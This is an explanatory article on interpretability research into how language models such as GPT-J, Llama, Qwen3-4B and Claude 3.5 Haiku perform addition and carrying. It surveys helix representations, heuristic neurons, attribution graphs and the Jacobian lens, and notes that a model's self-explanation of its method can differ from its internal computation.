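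Researchers don't yet know how often large models reach the same score by different mechanisms, and the small networks are a poor guide. Nanda's network had few enough training sums to memorize them all, but a large model can't do well on a large and varied test by recall alone. Varied training might also make shared methods more likely, since a model could use one adding circuit for thousands of kinds of problem. But a large model has room for many partial methods that each cover some of those kinds.

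Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and eventually a vast number. At some point the network might begin to use the symmetry that all skulls share, or it might accumulate more disconnected pieces while its pictures keep improving.

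## How large language models add numbers

GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, learned to add from general text and uses the same 28 layers for addition as for everything else. Researchers can't work out its whole calculation as Nanda and colleagues did for a one-layer network, so they choose one kind of sum and trace which parts of the model produce the answer. Three such studies describe addition in three different ways, although they use similar problems and two of the studies have models in common.

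### How researchers trace a calculation

The most common technique is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another problem. Suppose a model correctly answers 36 + 59, and researchers save its activations. They then run it on 21 + 59, but at one layer they overwrite the activations at "21" with those saved from "36". The effect is the change in the model's raw score for 95:

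$$\text{effect} = \text{score}_{\text{patched}}(95) - \text{score}_{\text{unpatched}}(95)$$

A large effect shows that later parts of the model use something in those activations, but not what they use, since the activations contain everything the layer has recorded about the number. To find out, researchers can overwrite the activations with values from a formula. If the model performs almost as well with these values as with the real ones, the formula captures most of what the model uses.

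Researchers can also remove a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many problems. If accuracy falls, the component contributed to the answers. If accuracy stays the same, another component may have done the same work. The reverse test keeps only a chosen set of components, a circuit, and replaces the rest with averages. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{model}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

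where s is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer. If s is 1 for the whole model, 0.2 with every component averaged out and 0.92 for the circuit, then F = 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. A high value shows that the circuit is enough for these problems, without explaining how it works.

A third technique maps the features that contribute to an answer. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore trained a substitute for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The substitute approximates the neurons' output with 30 million features, few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features raised or lowered one another's activity and the answer's score, and drew the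 result as a graph. Because the substitute differs somewhat from the real model, they treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In each of them, the activations at a number a roughly fit a formula with nine terms:

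$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first term grows steadily with the number. Each of the four cosine and sine pairs places the number on a circle that repeats after T steps. The matrix C maps the nine terms to the model's 4,096 activations. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. The height gives the number's size, and the position around the turn gives, for example, its last digit.

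To add two numbers, the model would rotate each circle, much as Nanda's network does on its clock. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Steps in the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

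The line can then distinguish 95 from 195. A model could in principle add with the line alone, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would be much less accurate that way because its record of a number's size is noisy. The two researchers compare the line to a slide rule and the circles to decimal digits.

Overwriting GPT-J's activations at the first number with values from the helix formula raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21. The real activations raised it by up to 8.34, so the formula reproduced about 86% of the effect. A polynomial with as many terms raised the score by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses something very close to a helix when it adds. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix reproduced only 66% of the effect, so the model probably uses other information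 for that task.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J adds two numbers, each of which it represents as a helix. A few attention heads, which copy information between tokens, bring the two helices to the last token. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. With only 1% of the neurons working normally and the rest fixed at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of the problems. Replacing those neurons' inputs with values from a helix-based formula kept about 75% of that performance.

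The evidence for the rotation is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons that turn two helices into one, but could not find the multiplication of cosines and sines that the trigonometric identities require. Some other method, such as a version of the Pizza algorithm, might produce the same helix. The helix for the sum also affected Llama3.1-8B's answers less than it affected the other two models' answers, although Llama3.1-8B is the most accurate of the three.

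Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied the skull networks, re-examined the same three models in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They compared how well several shapes fit the activations at the last token before the answer during addition and multiplication. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a torus or a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number. They consider this a refinement of the helix account.

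It was harder to determine which quantity a shape belongs to. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so activations that seem arranged by the last digit of the answer may instead be arranged by that smaller product. The researchers removed related quantities from the activations and counted a shape as a quantity's own only if this strengthened the evidence for the shape. By this strict rule, 81% of shapes came from a related quantity. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests, which checked whether a probe could find the quantity, whether it had a recognizable shape, whether the shape was its own, and whether the output depended on it. Shapes that came from a related quantity affected the output about as often as the others, so an intervention alone doesn't establish what a state represents.

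### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In Llama3-8B, they used numbers and results up to 1,000 and found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. The circuit contains most of the model's neuron blocks, so this score is less informative than it sounds, and it doesn't show what the neurons do.

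In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do arithmetic. Many of them respond to simple patterns. In the problem 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the numbers, such as being even. No single neuron picks out 158, but their combined contributions give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers.

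To test this, researchers removed all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular problem was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

These experiments show that the neurons matter for the kinds of problem their rules predict, but not that the rules describe the neurons completely. The researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types, but a neuron's activity only had to overlap with a rule by more than 60% to qualify. They also chose the types after looking at the neurons. Matching more neurons didn't guarantee a right answer. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong matched more of these neurons on average than problems it got right, but the neurons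 raised the right answer's score slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

Nanda's network replaced its memorized answers with a general method during training. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic, and found none. The heuristics were already present in that copy and gradually approached their final form in later ones.

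### Rough size and last digit

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that two main paths work on 36 + 59 at the same time:

1. On the first path, features for the rough size of the numbers activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. On the second path, features for the last digits activate a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". This activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
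3. The two results together favour 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The first path only needs to estimate the sum to within less than five, because the numbers ending in 5 on either side of the true sum, 95, are 85 and 105. The estimate also makes carrying unnecessary. Someone who adds the columns and forgets the carry gets 85, which the estimate rules out. The second path uses a small memorized table, as many people do when they add single digits.

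When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91. Both results support the idea of separate paths, but they don't follow one simple rule. If the model had added the remaining digit to itself, the answers would have been 98 and 92.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 plus 9" feature active outside explicit addition problems. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes started at minute 6 and the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.

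"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" does not report how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain overall. Its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, counting prompts of all kinds, and the paper warns that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, yet one found a helix and the other found heuristics, partly because they describe the calculation at different levels. A helix is a pattern across thousands of activations, while a heuristic describes when a single neuron is active. A neuron that draws on the ten-step circle could be most active for sums with a certain last digit, and anyone who studied that neuron alone would say it follows a last-digit rule. Claude's last-digit path could likewise be a description of what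 the ten-step circle does.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this reading. It identifies 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one circle size. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums, hours, weekdays and months. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. These neurons look more like parts of one method than like unrelated rules.

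Disagreement remains about how far the method extends. Rotation should work for any numbers the model places on the helix, whereas a neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps only with results in that range. Both studies cover only numbers that fit into one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents the size of numbers, which suggests that it treats three-digit numbers differently. This is evidence against a single general method in GPT-J.

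Training may also lead other models to use other methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained networks directly on addition. When each three-digit number was a single token, how the networks arranged numbers depended on the training procedure and the random starting point. When nine-digit numbers took three tokens each, the networks converged on similar circular arrangements. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that large language models rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to carry systematically, while small networks trained for the task can learn to do so. The models of late 2026 may therefore add differently from GPT-J.

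### Whether heuristics can represent numbers

A model that adds by heuristics may still represent numbers, because a heuristic is a rule, and Yetman's conditions apply to the states that the rule uses. Claude's feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" can only work if other states carry the rough sizes of the two numbers. Patching and swapping show that such states influence the answer in ways that fit what they seem to represent. These states also help with journal years and tables, so the behaviour is fairly robust. There is a good case that states for rough size and last digit meet all four conditions, at least for small numbers. A neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 represents at most that range.

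It is less certain what the states represent. Because the last digit is a feature of decimal notation, a model could track it without representing anything beyond the numeral. But Llama-3.1-8B also treats "August" as 8 when adding, even though the word contains no digits. This suggests that the model represents a number, although it might instead convert "August" to the numeral "8" and add that.

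Beckmann and Queloz use the term "principled understanding" only for cases where a compact circuit connects many facts. Claude's last-digit table comes close, because its 100 possible pairs of digits are enough to find the last digit of all 10,000 two-digit sums. The path that estimates the sum's size looks less compact, because it seems to need a separate entry for each combination of rough sizes.

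### What Claude wrote about its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in ordinary conversation, then asked how it had found the answer. It replied with the schoolbook method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for its answer contained the same features as before, for rough size and last digit, instead of a carried 1.

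According to the researchers, Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add because that helped it predict numbers. The reply is partly right, since Claude does combine the 6 and the 9. People often can't report how they do something either, and Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

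An explanation that a model writes after its answer is therefore poor evidence of how it found the answer. It is better evidence that the model can explain the schoolbook method, which Avigad counts among the abilities that make up understanding. Steps written before the answer can affect the answer, because they become part of the model's input. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", the carried 1 could have been part of the calculation. Even then, the activations that produced each written step might have followed some other method. One example also doesn't show how often a model's explanations are wrong.

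### Carrying in longer sums

Some models read and write numbers one digit at a time, so they can't treat a long number as a single point on a helix. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied one of them, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to predict carries from columns it hasn't reached yet.

Their explanation uses a quantity they call carry potential. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on, it is

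$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \cdots$$

and the carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, and 5 + 1 gives the 6 in 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with a small random error and then rounds down. If so, most mistakes should occur when Φ is close to a whole number, as they found. The best fit had a typical error of 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in error rates. With that error, the model would almost never make a mistake when Φ is 1.51, but at 0.98 it would carry a 1 by mistake about 34% of the time. The model would do little better than guess when a carry has to pass through a long run of nines, because Φ is then almost exactly 1 whether or not there is a carry.

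Probes on the last layer recovered the column's own sum (ignoring tens) with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%. Using probes to correct inconsistent digits raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Combining the probe for the column sum with the true carry got 96.0% of digits right, while combining the true column sum with the probe for the carry got only 90.5% right. Carries therefore seem to cause most of the mistakes.

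The evidence that Qwen3-4B uses this signal is weaker. Wen and colleagues shifted last-layer activations from the average for "digit 4, carry 1" towards the average for "digit 5, carry 2", and the output changed from 4 to 5. But the two averages also differ in the digit the model is about to write, so a shift at the last layer would probably raise the score for 5 even if the model kept no record of the carry. They acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that does the calculation. If their proposal is right, an answer that is off by one in some digit is poor evidence that a model can't carry, since the model may have had nearly the right value and rounded it the wrong way.

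### Intermediate results and the Jacobian lens

Many problems require an intermediate result that never appears in the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes (4 + 5) × 3 with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that its features for 4 + 5 raise the score for "9" and, when the text shows that more steps follow, also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication.

A newer tool can search for such values without a separate graph for every prompt. According to *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026), a summary of the research, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic released the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to write, now or later. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for a token v is

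$$\text{score}(v) = w_v \cdot J_\ell\, h$$

Here h is the list of activations at layer ℓ. J_ℓ measures how much a small change in each activation at layer ℓ changes each activation at the end of the network, averaged over many ordinary texts. The weights w_v turn the final activations into a score for v. In the example above, a high score for "9" in the middle layers would suggest that the model had computed 4 + 5.

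Researchers don't train the lens on labelled examples, so unlike a probe it can't learn to do the sum itself. But it can only find things that a single token can name, which rules out a carry potential of 1.51. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the value on this problem. Showing that requires an intervention. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that later layers can only use an intermediate result if it passes through these activations, so the result should be present in them, but it expresses doubt that the activations have all the properties Anthropic attributes to them.

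*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the lens to additions with written steps. In the step "8+1 (carry) = 9", the lens gave the correct result a probability of 0.848 just before the 9 appeared. Just before the carried 1, the lens's five most probable tokens were all versions of the word "carry", and the digit 1 ranked 82nd. The model may have represented that a carry was due but not yet computed its value at that layer, or it may have held the value in a form the lens can't read. A single reading can't distinguish between these explanations.

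### From a sum to a proof

Tracing also works on some questions outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. A direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active, so even on a two-step question, two mechanisms can contribute to the right answer.

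A mathematical proof is much harder to trace than a sum. Each graph explains the choice of one token, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. A model also rereads its own text as it writes a proof, so an explanation would have to connect thousands of these choices. The graphs don't explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw on. A sum has only two numbers to find, but choosing which earlier result to use is a large part of writing a proof.

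Researchers who study addition also know in advance what to look for, because the written methods specify every digit, carry and partial product. Nobody has a similar list of parts for the idea of using class field towers to disprove the unit distance conjecture. Gangloff observes that research on how language models do mathematics internally has mostly been about arithmetic. Gangloff's study of abstract concepts shows only that a probe can detect whether an object is an instance of a given structure. None of these studies explains why a model chose one theorem over another at any step of a proof.
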